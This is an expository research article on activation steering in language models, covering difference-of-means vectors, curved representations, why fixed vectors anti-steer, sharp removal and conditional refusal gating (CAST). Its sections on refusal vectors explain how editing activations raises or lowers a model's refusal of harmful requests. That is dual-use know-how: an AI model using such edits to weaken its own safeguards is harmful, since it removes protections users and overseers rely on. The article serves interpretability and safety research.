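# Conditional and context-dependent activation steering as a remedy for global steering directions

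## Steering with one direction and what a curved representation would need

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the values the model computes as it runs. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, and prompting changes its input. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats steering as a form of adaptation alongside these two, one that acts locally and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The usual method adds the same vector for every input. This simplicity is much of its appeal, but the method relies on an assumption about how models store concepts. Conditional and context-dependent steering drops part of that assumption and makes the intervention depend on the model's current internal state.

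### The standard update

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector called the activation, h, which contains 4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B, a common research model. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update and adds the update to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The model uses that total to pick its next token, so editing the residual stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) points out.

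To find a vector worth adding, researchers usually collect one set of texts that show a behaviour and another set that do not, run the model on both, and subtract one average activation from the other:

v = (mean of h over texts with the behaviour) − (mean of h over texts without it)

This is the difference-of-means vector. Whatever the two sets share cancels in the subtraction, and what separates them on average remains. An earlier method, Activation Addition, had subtracted a single pair of prompts; *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of contrasting pairs to reduce the noise. Then, while the model generates text, a small piece of code at one layer swaps h for

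h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. The 2023 method does this at every token position after the prompt, whereas the main experiments in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) do it only at the position just before the answer.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises several other ways of finding v. One, Inference-Time Intervention, trains a probe (a small classifier) on each attention head, a component that carries information between token positions, and steers only the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. Another takes the first principal component, the line of greatest variation, of many difference vectors. All of these methods store the direction they find and add it to the activations.

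The same value of α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because the length of the activation h varies a good deal with depth and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes this problem and sets the size of the step as a fraction of the length of h. The size of the step then depends on the length of h, but its direction remains fixed.

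### One direction, valid everywhere

*IDEEA* (2026) calls this family input-independent steering and identifies its central limitation as using the same direction regardless of input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes a related criticism. The standard update does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so two activations that start in different places get the same shift and end in different places.

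The usual reason to expect one direction to be enough is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a high-level concept (truthfulness, sentiment, refusal) as a direction in activation space. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats this hypothesis as the foundation of representation engineering. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a formal version for yes-or-no attributes, in which a direction represents an attribute if adding a multiple of it to the model's representation of the context raises the probability that the attribute holds. This can be read as a claim about every starting point, which is what a global direction needs, or as a much weaker claim about typical ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family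 of hypotheses, so evidence for one need not support the others.

The difference-of-means method cannot show whether a concept is represented as a single direction, because it returns a vector for any two sets of texts, whatever shape their activations form. Experiments such as those in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) have found that the effect of a fixed vector varies widely from input to input. A curved representation, such as a circle, could explain this variation.

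### The circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B's activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. The circle is an example of an activation manifold, a low-dimensional, possibly curved surface near which a model's natural activations for some concept lie. It is one-dimensional because a single angle θ specifies a position on it, but it takes a two-dimensional plane to contain it.

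Give the circle radius 1 and put its centre at the origin. An activation at angle θ is then h = (cos θ, sin θ), and the tangent direction there, the direction of travel along the circle, is

t(θ) = (−sin θ, cos θ).

At θ = 0 the tangent points straight up. At 90° it points left, and at 180° it points down. Now steer with the fixed vector v = (0, 1), which points up everywhere. For a small push, the distance v carries the activation around the circle is proportional to the dot product

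v · t(θ) = cos θ.

Adding v moves the activation forwards around the circle between −90° and 90°, where the cosine is positive, and backwards between 90° and 270°, where it is negative. At exactly 90° the cosine is zero because v points outwards along the radius, so adding it pushes the activation off the circle without moving it around. The forward movement averages to zero over the whole circle.

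Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, 51.4° apart, with Monday at −25.7° and Tuesday at 25.7°. (Real spacing is only roughly even. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured gaps of 44° to 60° in Llama 3.1 8B.) A researcher who built a "one day later" vector by subtracting Monday from Tuesday would get (0, 0.87), which is the upward vector again. Adding it to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding it to Tuesday gives a point at 55°, well short of Wednesday at 77° and more than 1.5 times as far from the centre as any day. That activation is off-manifold, meaning it is far from any the model produces by itself. Adding the vector to Friday, on the far side of the circle, shifts it 41° backwards, most of the way to Thursday. This is a toy version of anti-steering, in which steering moves behaviour the opposite way from the one intended.

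How much this matters depends on curvature, the rate at which the tangent turns per unit of distance. For a circle, curvature is one over the radius. Ten degrees from where v fits perfectly, 98% of the push still goes along the circle. So a global direction is a good approximation if the natural activations for a concept occupy an arc that is short relative to the circle's radius. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic data, with two classes of points placed on patches of spheres of adjustable radius. Its curved steering method consistently beat the straight one only when the spheres were small.

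A geodesic is the shortest path between two points along a curve or surface. Between opposite points of the unit circle, the geodesic has length π, about 3.14, while the straight line has length 2. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as choosing a way to measure length in activation space and then following the shortest path. If length is measured the same way everywhere, that path is a straight line, and adding αv is a step along it. If distances count as longer where natural activations are rare, the path bends to follow the manifold. Manifold steering moves an activation along a curve or surface fitted to natural activations.

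Raval and colleagues used the ratio of the two distances to test for bending in real activations for four concepts, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They trained autoencoders (networks that compress activations to a few coordinates and rebuild them), used them to compute geodesics, and compared the two distances for 500 random pairs of points per concept. Many ratios were well above 1, by amounts that varied between concepts. This suggests bending but doesn't establish it, because they measure the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates, so a decoder that stretched space without bending it would also raise the ratio. Their method is also designed to lengthen paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, which will often be regions with little data.

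### Letting the intervention depend on the activation

All the remedies for a single direction fit one formula:

h′ = h + α g(h) v(h)

Here g(h) is a gate, a function usually between 0 and 1, and v(h) is a local direction that can vary with the activation. If v(h) always has length one, it sets only the direction of the update, and the gate sets the size. Setting g to 1 and v(h) to a constant gives the standard update.

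The formula involves four choices. A gate that returns only 0 or 1 controls whether to steer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes selective methods with this aim, which is to intervene only when necessary. A gate with intermediate values controls how much to steer, and the function v(h) sets the direction. The fourth choice is the layer. Because every layer has its own activations, a method can act at one layer or at several with a different vector at each, as in the notation of *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025).

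Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, make the first three choices at once. Their gate compares the prompt's activation with a reference set of familiar prompts. It stays at 1 up to a chosen percentile of unfamiliarity, then falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 for a prompt stranger than anything in the set. A second factor sets the amount:

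s(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos(h, μ)))

where μ is the normalised difference-of-means direction and κ a constant. It is close to 0 for an activation that already points along μ, one half for an activation at right angles to it, and close to 1 for one that points the other way, which answers the complaint about behaviour already present. The direction is a weighted average of the directions towards nearby desired examples, minus a similar average for undesired ones, and the method recomputes it after each of several small steps.

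"Riemannian" in that title refers to a sphere. Dalili and colleagues measured four models and found that activations at one layer vary in length by only 2.5% to 7.3%. They therefore keep the length fixed and change only the vector's direction. But a sphere in several thousand dimensions still allows movement in almost every direction, so staying on it does not ensure that steering follows the curve on which a particular concept lies.

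Of the four choices, only a direction that turns with h can follow the tangent everywhere on the circle. A gate in front of the fixed v = (0, 1) can switch steering off for the half of the points that would go backwards. This is better than moving them backwards, but they stay where they are. A gate that can turn negative can reverse the push on that half, but it fails at 90°, where no multiple of v has any component along the circle. Close to 90°, each unit of forward movement brings tan θ units of movement off the circle. Using a separate vector for each layer doesn't solve this, because the vector is still constant within a layer, and the same cosine applies if that layer holds a circle.

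On a circle, such a direction is the tangent, which is h rotated by a quarter turn. v(h) is therefore a linear function of the activation, and it can be computed from two stored vectors that span the plane, with weights read off from h. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as "linear" in the sense that each lies in a flat low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. A large step along the correct tangent still leaves the circle, since a tangent line touches it at only one point. A method has to take small steps and recompute the tangent after each one, or travel along the curve itself.

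### Curved, clustered or stratified

Researchers observe a finite number of activations and draw a smooth curve through their averages, so the stretches between the averages are interpolated. The discussion so far has assumed that every point on the circle is a possible state of the model, but the activations may instead form a handful of separate clusters arranged in a ring. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the weekday circle behaves more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring.

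Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model activation space as clusters from the start. They describe each activation as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are the few directions in which activations in that region typically vary (ten, in their experiments), and z holds the coordinates along them. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 such regions to 100 million activations from each layer they studied, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Two kinds of steering follow. One adds an offset Wₖz, a direction that is valid inside the region. The other moves part of the way to the centre:

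h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ = h + α(μₖ − h)

The rewritten form shows that this is also a local direction, v(h) = μₖ − h, which points from the current activation h to the target μₖ.

Clusters therefore need a different kind of local steering from curves. The method has to identify the region an activation is in, or the one it should reach. A fixed vector may work well within a region, but the direction can change abruptly between regions. Moving the activation the right distance also matters more, because the model may not ordinarily produce activations in the space between clusters. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations for different human languages sit in separate basins, regions where small disturbances grow little, and its steering method picks a strength for each input so that the activation lands inside one. The distinction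 between curves and clusters depends partly on resolution. Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions tend to have related meanings and together cover broader concepts, and enough small flat patches can follow any smooth curve. Regions form a curve rather than a row of clusters if natural activations fill the gaps between them.

A third possibility is a stratified space, a union of pieces with different dimensions, such as a sheet with a thread hanging from it. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) proposes this structure for language-model embeddings, with different pieces for different domains or concepts. One can test for it by counting the points within a small distance r of a given point. On a surface of dimension d, this count grows like r to the power d, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of r has slope d. If the slope rises as r increases, the point probably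 sits on a thin "flare" that sticks out of a thicker bulk, as *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) describes.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, ran statistical tests of this kind on four models, and all four failed the test for a single smooth manifold. Three of them, GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B, also failed a looser test that allows the dimension to fall, but not rise, as the ball widens. A failure at a given token can mean either a true break in the surface or very sharp bending, so it does not establish stratification. The tests also concern token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, while steering usually acts much deeper. Robinson and colleagues prove that breaks can persist into the output of a generic transformer under certain conditions on the dimensions involved. This makes the result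 relevant to deeper layers, although the tests did not measure them.

If activations at the steering layer are stratified, they lie on pieces of different dimensions, and the number of directions that keep an activation on its piece varies. There are two such directions along a curve and a whole plane of them on a surface. A steering method would have to identify an activation's piece and that piece's dimension before choosing a direction. Where a curve meets a surface, there is no single tangent space, and a v(h) that varies smoothly with h will average across the junction and may point off both pieces.

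## Finding out why a single direction fails

Steering can depend on the activation in several places in the formula h′ = h + αg(h)v(h), and each kind of dependence fixes a different fault, so it makes sense to find the fault before adding any condition. A gate doesn't help if the vector points the wrong way on the inputs where the gate opens, and a local direction is unnecessary if one vector suits every input and only the strength is wrong. The checks below need only the contrasting pairs that produced the vector and a held-out set of inputs.

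| Check, in order | Result | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect of steering on each input, at several strengths | Right way at small α, wrong way at large α | Lower strength, or strength that varies by input |
| 2. Share of inputs that move the wrong way at every positive strength | Large, and a probe can recognise these inputs beforehand | A gate that leaves them alone |
| 3. Cosine between each pair's activation difference and the mean vector | Low | A better-built vector, or a local direction |
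| 4. Spread in the lengths of those differences | Wide, while the cosines are high | Strength that varies by input |
| 5. Separate vectors for groups of inputs | Similar within a group, different between groups | One vector per group, or a direction that turns with h |

If nearly all inputs move the right way by similar amounts, the fixed vector is good enough and the later checks are unnecessary.

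### The effect on each input

An average can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If steering raises a score by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean effect is still +0.8. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of steering's effect on individual inputs. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions that a language model had written to test traits and opinions. For each question, they calculated the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They repeated the calculation at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope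 of the line is the steerability of that input, and a negative slope means anti-steering.

The slopes varied widely for every behaviour, and on several datasets almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. The slopes tended to form a single broad peak on datasets where steering worked well. On datasets where it worked badly, such as one on preferring small immediate rewards, they more often formed two clusters, and in some cases one cluster was below zero. Two clusters suggest that the vector affects two kinds of input differently. A gate or a second vector might help in such cases, though a gate would only leave inputs with negative slopes unsteered.

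Part of the split came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answer options so that "A" and "B" stood for the behaviour equally often, and likewise "Yes" and "No". The models were still easier to steer when one particular option stood for the behaviour, and that option varied by dataset. This bias explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others. Anti-steering is therefore weak evidence of a curved representation until someone has ruled out the answer format as the cause.

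### Direction or length

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that reached a wider audience in 2026, asked what distinguishes the datasets that steer well from those that don't. Braun used 36 of the same multiple-choice datasets and steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. Each vector came from 250 pairs, and 500 other questions served as the test. A pair is one question followed by either of its two answers, so pair i gives an activation difference

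Δᵢ = h(question i, answer with the behaviour) − h(question i, answer without it)

and the steering vector v is the average of the Δᵢ. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the Δᵢ and v. It would be 1 if every difference pointed the same way.

About a third of all test inputs moved the wrong way at α = 1, with the share for single datasets running from 3% to 50%. Directional agreement predicted which datasets these were. It had statistically significant rank correlations with all three of Braun's measures of success: the average effect, the share of anti-steered inputs, and the dataset's rank by slope. Higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer reversals. A second predictor was how well the two sets of activations separate when projected onto the line through their means:

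d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

Where d′ was high, steering also worked better.

Braun concluded that inconsistency in the direction of the differences Δᵢ, not in their length, is the primary cause of unreliable steering. The lengths had a roughly bell-shaped distribution in every dataset, and steerable and unsteerable datasets looked alike once each length was divided by its dataset's average. A wide or two-peaked spread could have explained the failures, because a single value of α suits all inputs only if the differences have similar lengths. The datasets did differ in the ratio of the average length of the Δᵢ to the length of v, which was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least. This ratio is higher when the differences point in different directions, because they cancel in the average and leave a short v.

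The ratio also indicates how much the Δᵢ disagree in direction. The length of v equals the average over i of |Δᵢ| times the cosine between Δᵢ and v. If |Δᵢ| and the cosine are uncorrelated within a dataset, the average cosine is about one over the ratio. This is roughly 0.5 for the best datasets and below 0.25 for the worst, corresponding to angles of about 60° and more than 75°. So even for behaviours that steer well, the Δᵢ are far from sharing a single direction, and reliable steering evidently doesn't require them to.

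Braun calls the link between low agreement and reversals correlational, and one experiment in the thesis gives reason to doubt that low agreement causes them. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which added an instruction or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Several of these raised directional agreement sharply, so that vectors from only 10 pairs were stable, but none steered clearly better. Between 29% and 43% of test inputs still moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper by Braun and colleagues, reports the same range. Agreement probably rose without improving steering because every pair in those formats differs by the same added text, which makes the differences similar whatever the model does with the question. Agreement is therefore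 useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but it would be misleading as a target to optimise.

Low agreement between the individual differences and their average v also doesn't show that the behaviour's representation is curved. For example, each difference could be Δᵢ = b ± c, where b is the effect of the behaviour, c is the effect of the answer letter at right angles to b, and the sign is random. The letter effects cancel in the average, so v = b, which is the correct direction for every input. But if c is about four times as long as b, the cosine between each difference and v is just under 0.25, even though the representation is straight.

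The separation measure needs similar care if the remedy is a gate, because only a test on fresh inputs shows whether a probe can recognise the cases that need steering. Braun trained linear classifiers on 500 positive and 500 negative activations, and they separated even the less steerable datasets with little or no overlap. However, this separation was measured on the training activations, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

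### What rescaling can repair

If direction is the main fault, changing α alone should not repair most failures. For a small push, the change in behaviour on input i is approximately

α (gᵢ · v)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the behaviour score at that input's activation. A larger positive α makes the change bigger without altering its sign. A negative α flips every input at once, so a vector that reverses 40% of inputs becomes one that reverses the other 60%. Giving each input its own sign would work, but someone would first have to know which inputs reverse, which is the problem a gate already has.

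The geometry supports the same conclusion. For a given pair, the best multiple of v accounts for only a fraction of Δᵢ's squared length, equal to the squared cosine of the angle between v and Δᵢ. This fraction is 25% at a cosine of 0.5 and about 6% at 0.25. No choice of α can supply the rest, though the rest may be irrelevant to the behaviour, as the answer letter was above.

Some experiments support this. Tan and colleagues' negative slopes come from seven steering strengths, so increasing the strength on those inputs tends to make things worse. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested a crude rescaling, multiplying the vector by −1, in cases where the vector had pushed the model the wrong way on average. On harmful requests at layer 10 of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model refused 44% of the time with the original vector, which was supposed to strengthen refusal.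 Flipping the vector raised the rate to 68%, still below the unsteered model's 78%. On sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), flipping made the results worse in 6 of 10 conditions.

However, none of these experiments gave each input its own steering strength, so the inference remains partly untested. Braun's lengths describe training pairs, not how far a new input's activation has to move before the answer changes. Even if all the Δᵢ are equally long, an input on which the model strongly prefers the other answer will need stronger steering. Adjusting the strength for each input could still help those that move in the right direction but stop short or overshoot, though it is unlikely to fix reversals.

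### Whether the disagreement follows the activation

An average cosine of 0.5 between the inputs' difference vectors and the global direction can arise in different ways. The inputs might form two equal groups whose vectors are 120° apart, or all the difference vectors might share one component and otherwise scatter at random. The average cosine between two randomly chosen difference vectors is about 0.25 in both cases, but the distributions differ. With two groups, half of these pairwise cosines are near 1 and half near −0.5, whereas with random scatter almost all of them are near 0.25.

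If groups show up, the fifth check is to build a vector for each group and test it on held-out inputs from its own group and from the others. Answer format is the easiest grouping to start with, given what Tan and colleagues found, followed by topic and then by clusters of activations. In Braun's experiments, a vector built from about 100 pairs reached a cosine of 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs on most datasets, and one built from about 150 pairs reached 0.95. Ten groups would therefore need a thousand pairs or more. A per-group vector built from a handful of examples may perform worse than the pooled vector simply because it is noisy.

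The sign of a smooth curve is that nearby activations have similar differences and the similarity fades with distance, without forming clean groups. "One day later" would show this pattern around the weekday circle. Raval and colleagues' ratio of curved to straight distances gives separate evidence of bending, but it doesn't measure whether v reverses.

The remaining possibility is that the differences Δᵢ point in different directions, but in a way unrelated to h. A local direction v(h) can't fix this, because the activation doesn't contain the information needed to choose which way to push. A simple test is to predict each held-out Δᵢ from the differences of the pairs whose starting activations are closest. If this does no better than predicting v every time, it makes more sense to work on the vector itself or on where it is added to the model.

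### A vector from the wrong place

A vector can fail because it came from the wrong activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the text and token positions that supplied the activations and kept the rest of the steering procedure fixed. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards mentioning a given thing, adopting a style or persona, refusing, or answering with nonsense. An output counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

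| Text that supplied the activations | Position read | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | Last token | 0.476 |
| Instruction and question, no answer | Mean over tokens | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 0.248 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Mean over tokens | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean over tokens | 0.198 |

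The answer-only text displays the behaviour most plainly but gives the weakest vectors. Ye and colleagues argue that a useful vector comes from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour, which they call the execution boundary. Later activations reflect what the model has already written. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has finished the task once the answer appears. Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it. Averaging over a whole answer sometimes works, which fits their explanation because a model partway through an emoji-filled reply is still preparing the next emoji. When they removed the about-to-produce direction from vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

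They also proposed a cleaner construction, tail subtraction. It takes the activation at the end of a prompt that sets up the behaviour and subtracts the activation at the end of the same question and unfinished answer without the set-up. This cancels the contribution of the local wording. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, tail subtraction raised average success for mean vectors from 0.60 to 0.86 on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.35 to 0.55 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.73 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Since the result is still one global direction with no dependence on h, gains of this size mean that the failure of a badly sourced vector can easily be mistaken for a failure of global steering.

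This is in tension with Braun's finding that the type of training prompt hardly matters. Some of Braun's formats read the activation just before the answer and others at the answer token, so if Ye and colleagues are right, the first group should have worked better. But the two studies measured different things. Braun scored a choice between two answer tokens at a fixed layer and strength. The test prompts had the same format as some of the training prompts, which Braun notes may have favoured the vectors trained on that format. Ye and colleagues scored free text and reported the best result from a search over layers and strengths. Their leading sources still beat answer-only averages when they chose the settings on separate questions. But a success rate doesn't measure how many inputs moved the wrong way, so the experiments leave open whether a better source reduces anti-steering or only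 makes steering stronger on inputs that already moved the right way.

Steering can also fail because the vector is applied at the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a training-free check that applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation and records how often the top token is the correct answer. Across 24 two-answer concepts and five models, the highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. On Gemma 2 2B, a vector for sequences such as the days of the week did nothing at the middle layer, a common default, but worked well at layer 24 of 26.

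Billa also trains a small neural network on the same activations. If the network finds the answer where the direct reading fails, Billa concludes that the concept is present in a nonlinear form and needs a nonlinear method. This is a weak reason to try a local direction. On geography questions the network scored 100% while Gemma itself answered only 60% correctly, so the network had probably learned some of the answers itself. A low direct reading can also mean that the concept lies along a straight direction that later layers have not yet turned towards the output. Trying another layer takes less work than trying a local direction.

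### The steering Hessian

Azizi and colleagues blame a small part of the vector. Their starting point is a loss that measures how badly steering with v achieves its aim:

L(v) = average over inputs of −log p(target token | h + αv)

The target token is one that signals the intended behaviour, such as the "I" that begins "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian is the matrix H of second derivatives of L with respect to v. For a direction u of length one, the number uᵀHu gives the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as v moves along u. Directions in which this number is large in size are sharp, and those in which it is close to zero are flat. The main term of H is

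α² × average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J holds the derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation and p is the vector of output probabilities. Sharp directions are thus mostly the ones that the later layers amplify into large changes of output.

The correction, sharp removal, subtracts the part of v that lies along the 15 sharpest directions e₁ to e₁₅:

v_clean = v − Σ (eᵢ · v) eᵢ

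This part accounts for only 1% to 5% of the squared length of v, so the cleaned vector's cosine similarity with the original is above 0.97. Estimating the directions takes 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

Azizi and colleagues tested steering for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, at three layers of each model, for a total of 36 conditions. They isolated the sharp part of the steering vector, rescaled it to the full vector's length and steered with it alone. The anti-steer rate ranged from 53% to 100% across conditions, and was 100% for refusal at all three Llama layers.

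These rates look less dramatic when compared with those of random directions, the control. Azizi and colleagues count an input as anti-steered if the steered model gives the target token a lower probability than an opposing token. Unlike Braun, they don't subtract the unsteered model's baseline, so an input can count as anti-steered even if steering moved it most of the way toward favoring the target token. Random directions had anti-steering rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. Of the 36 rates for sharp directions, 18 fall inside that range, one falls below it and 17 lie above. Sharp directions look distinctly harmful for Llama on sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, and for Qwen on refusal, but for Mistral on refusal their rates of 61% to 72% look similar to those of random directions.

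The evidence from generated text is stronger. Sharp removal beat the original vector in all 25 conditions tested, across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. On Qwen, the original vector cut refusal of harmful requests from 78% to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. On Llama, refusal fell from 62% to 24–52% with the original vector and rose to about 75% with the cleaned one.

Two features of the set-up could inflate the gain. First, each vector came from only 20 contrasting pairs, far fewer than Braun needed for a stable one, so sharp removal may partly be repairing noise from a small sample. Second, the main comparison used a single, fairly high strength α for each task (3 for sentiment and sycophancy, 5 for refusal). In a separate comparison, the uncorrected vector reached 92% refusal at the same Qwen layer where it had scored 44%, so the damage depends heavily on the settings,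 and a lower α might have avoided some of it.

"Curvature" can mean two things here. The curvature of an activation manifold describes where natural activations lie and doesn't depend on a loss. The steering Hessian describes how the model's output responds as an activation moves. Either can be present without the other. Suppose a concept has a perfectly straight representation, which the model reads through one direction w, so that the probability of the target token is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w · h)). The steering Hessian for one input is then α²p(1 − p)wwᵀ, which has a single sharp direction, w. Conversely, a loss that falls in proportion to height has a Hessian of zero everywhere, even if the activations lie on the weekday circle and a fixed upward vector moves half of them backwards.

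In the straight example, w is also the best direction to steer along, and removing it would remove the whole effect, so sharpness alone doesn't prove harm. Azizi and colleagues attribute the harm to amplification that varies erratically from input to input, but H is an average over inputs and doesn't measure that variation. They did check whether the sharp directions were just the ones in which activations vary most. In one layer of Qwen, the 15 sharpest directions and the 15 directions of greatest variance overlapped about as little as two random sets would. This check distinguishes sharpness from variance, but it doesn't measure how the manifold bends.

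Sharp removal is an alternative to local steering that keeps g(h) at 1 and v(h) constant. If it repairs a failing vector, a few of that vector's components caused the failure, and the steering didn't need a gate or a turning direction. The cleaned vector is still fixed, so it can't handle the circle. If a gate or local direction has only beaten an uncorrected vector built from few pairs or from the wrong positions, we don't yet know that the steering needed to depend on h.

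## Steering only when a condition is detected

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse harmless ones too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Lee, Padhi and colleagues added a refusal vector to the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, which then refused 92% of ordinary instructions because nothing confined the vector to prompts that called for refusal. Their remedy, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), keeps the fixed vector but applies it through a hard gate, a g(h) that returns only 0 or 1.

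### Two vectors from contrasting prompts

CAST needs a behaviour vector v, which is an ordinary steering vector, and a condition vector c, used only to recognise a kind of prompt. Both come from contrasting sets of text.

For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests, and combined each with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), which made 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the attached opening only.

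For the condition "this prompt is harmful", they had a language model write 90 prompts in each of the 45 harm categories of Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. They paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random Alpaca instruction and averaged the activations over each whole prompt.

The remaining steps are the same for both vectors. At each layer, they subtracted the mean μ of all the examples and took the first principal component of what was left:

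vector = first principal component of {h⁺ᵢ − μ, h⁻ᵢ − μ}

Without the subtraction, this component could point from the origin towards the average activation, regardless of how the two sets differ. Even with the subtraction, it matches the difference between the sets only if that difference is the largest remaining source of variation. The difference-of-means vector doesn't depend on this condition. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of extracting the refusal vector might work better.

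CAST computes a separate v and c for each layer but uses only some of them. In Hermes 2 Pro, it checks the harmfulness condition at layer 7 and adds behaviour vectors at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, with α = 1.7. The check comes before the steering in the same pass, so it uses an activation that the steering hasn't yet changed.

### The check and its threshold

The CAST update is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj h)) αv, where proj h = (c · h / c · c) c

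Here proj h is the projection of h onto c, sim is the cosine between two vectors, and f is 1 if the cosine is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. On some layers, f is instead 1 when the cosine is below θ.

The projection lies along c and never points away from h, so the cosine simplifies to

sim = |c · h| / (|c| |h|)

This is the absolute value of the cosine between the activation and the condition vector. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a tanh function, which barely changes values near zero. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so two activations of the same length with components of +3 and −3 along c give the same value.

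That is probably not a serious flaw, because the two kinds of prompt are unlikely to sit on opposite sides of the origin. CAST subtracts μ when it builds c but not when it checks h, so the component that all activations share stays in h. If that component is large along c, the cosines for both kinds of prompt have the same sign and differ only in size. Either kind can then have the larger cosine, which would explain why the direction of the comparison varies between layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the cosine falls below 0.048, so it treats prompts that are less aligned with the harmfulness vector as harmful.

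A grid search chooses the settings. It records the cosine for every training prompt at each candidate layer, usually in the first half of the model, and tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts that open the gate, FP the number of harmless prompts that open it, and FN the number of harmful prompts that don't. Each model needs its own search. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr, another model in the study.

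The margin can be very thin. In a worked example for IBM's steering toolkit, Lee, Padhi and colleagues, in *CAST*, made Hermes 2 Pro refuse questions about legal matters, with a gate that opens below 0.038 at layer 7. Four ordinary prompts had cosines of 0.0394 to 0.0416, and four legal ones had cosines of 0.0296 to 0.0352. If the tanh step makes no difference, the eight angles to c lie within 0.7° of each other. The gate sorted all eight correctly. A threshold of 0.040 would have made the model refuse three of the ordinary requests, two of them for short stories about pets, and a threshold of 0.034 would have let through a question about medical malpractice. (The toolkit calls this setting "larger", because the threshold is larger than the cosine when steering switches on.)

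The F1 score for the legal condition was 0.829, which doesn't show how many errors were missed legal prompts and how many were false detections. With equal numbers of legal and other prompts, the gate could miss 29% of the legal prompts and never open for the others, or miss none and open for 41% of the others. Changing the threshold θ reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the gate opens below the threshold, raising θ makes it open for more harmful prompts but also for more harmless ones. Lee and colleagues describe this control but used only the thresholds with the best F1.

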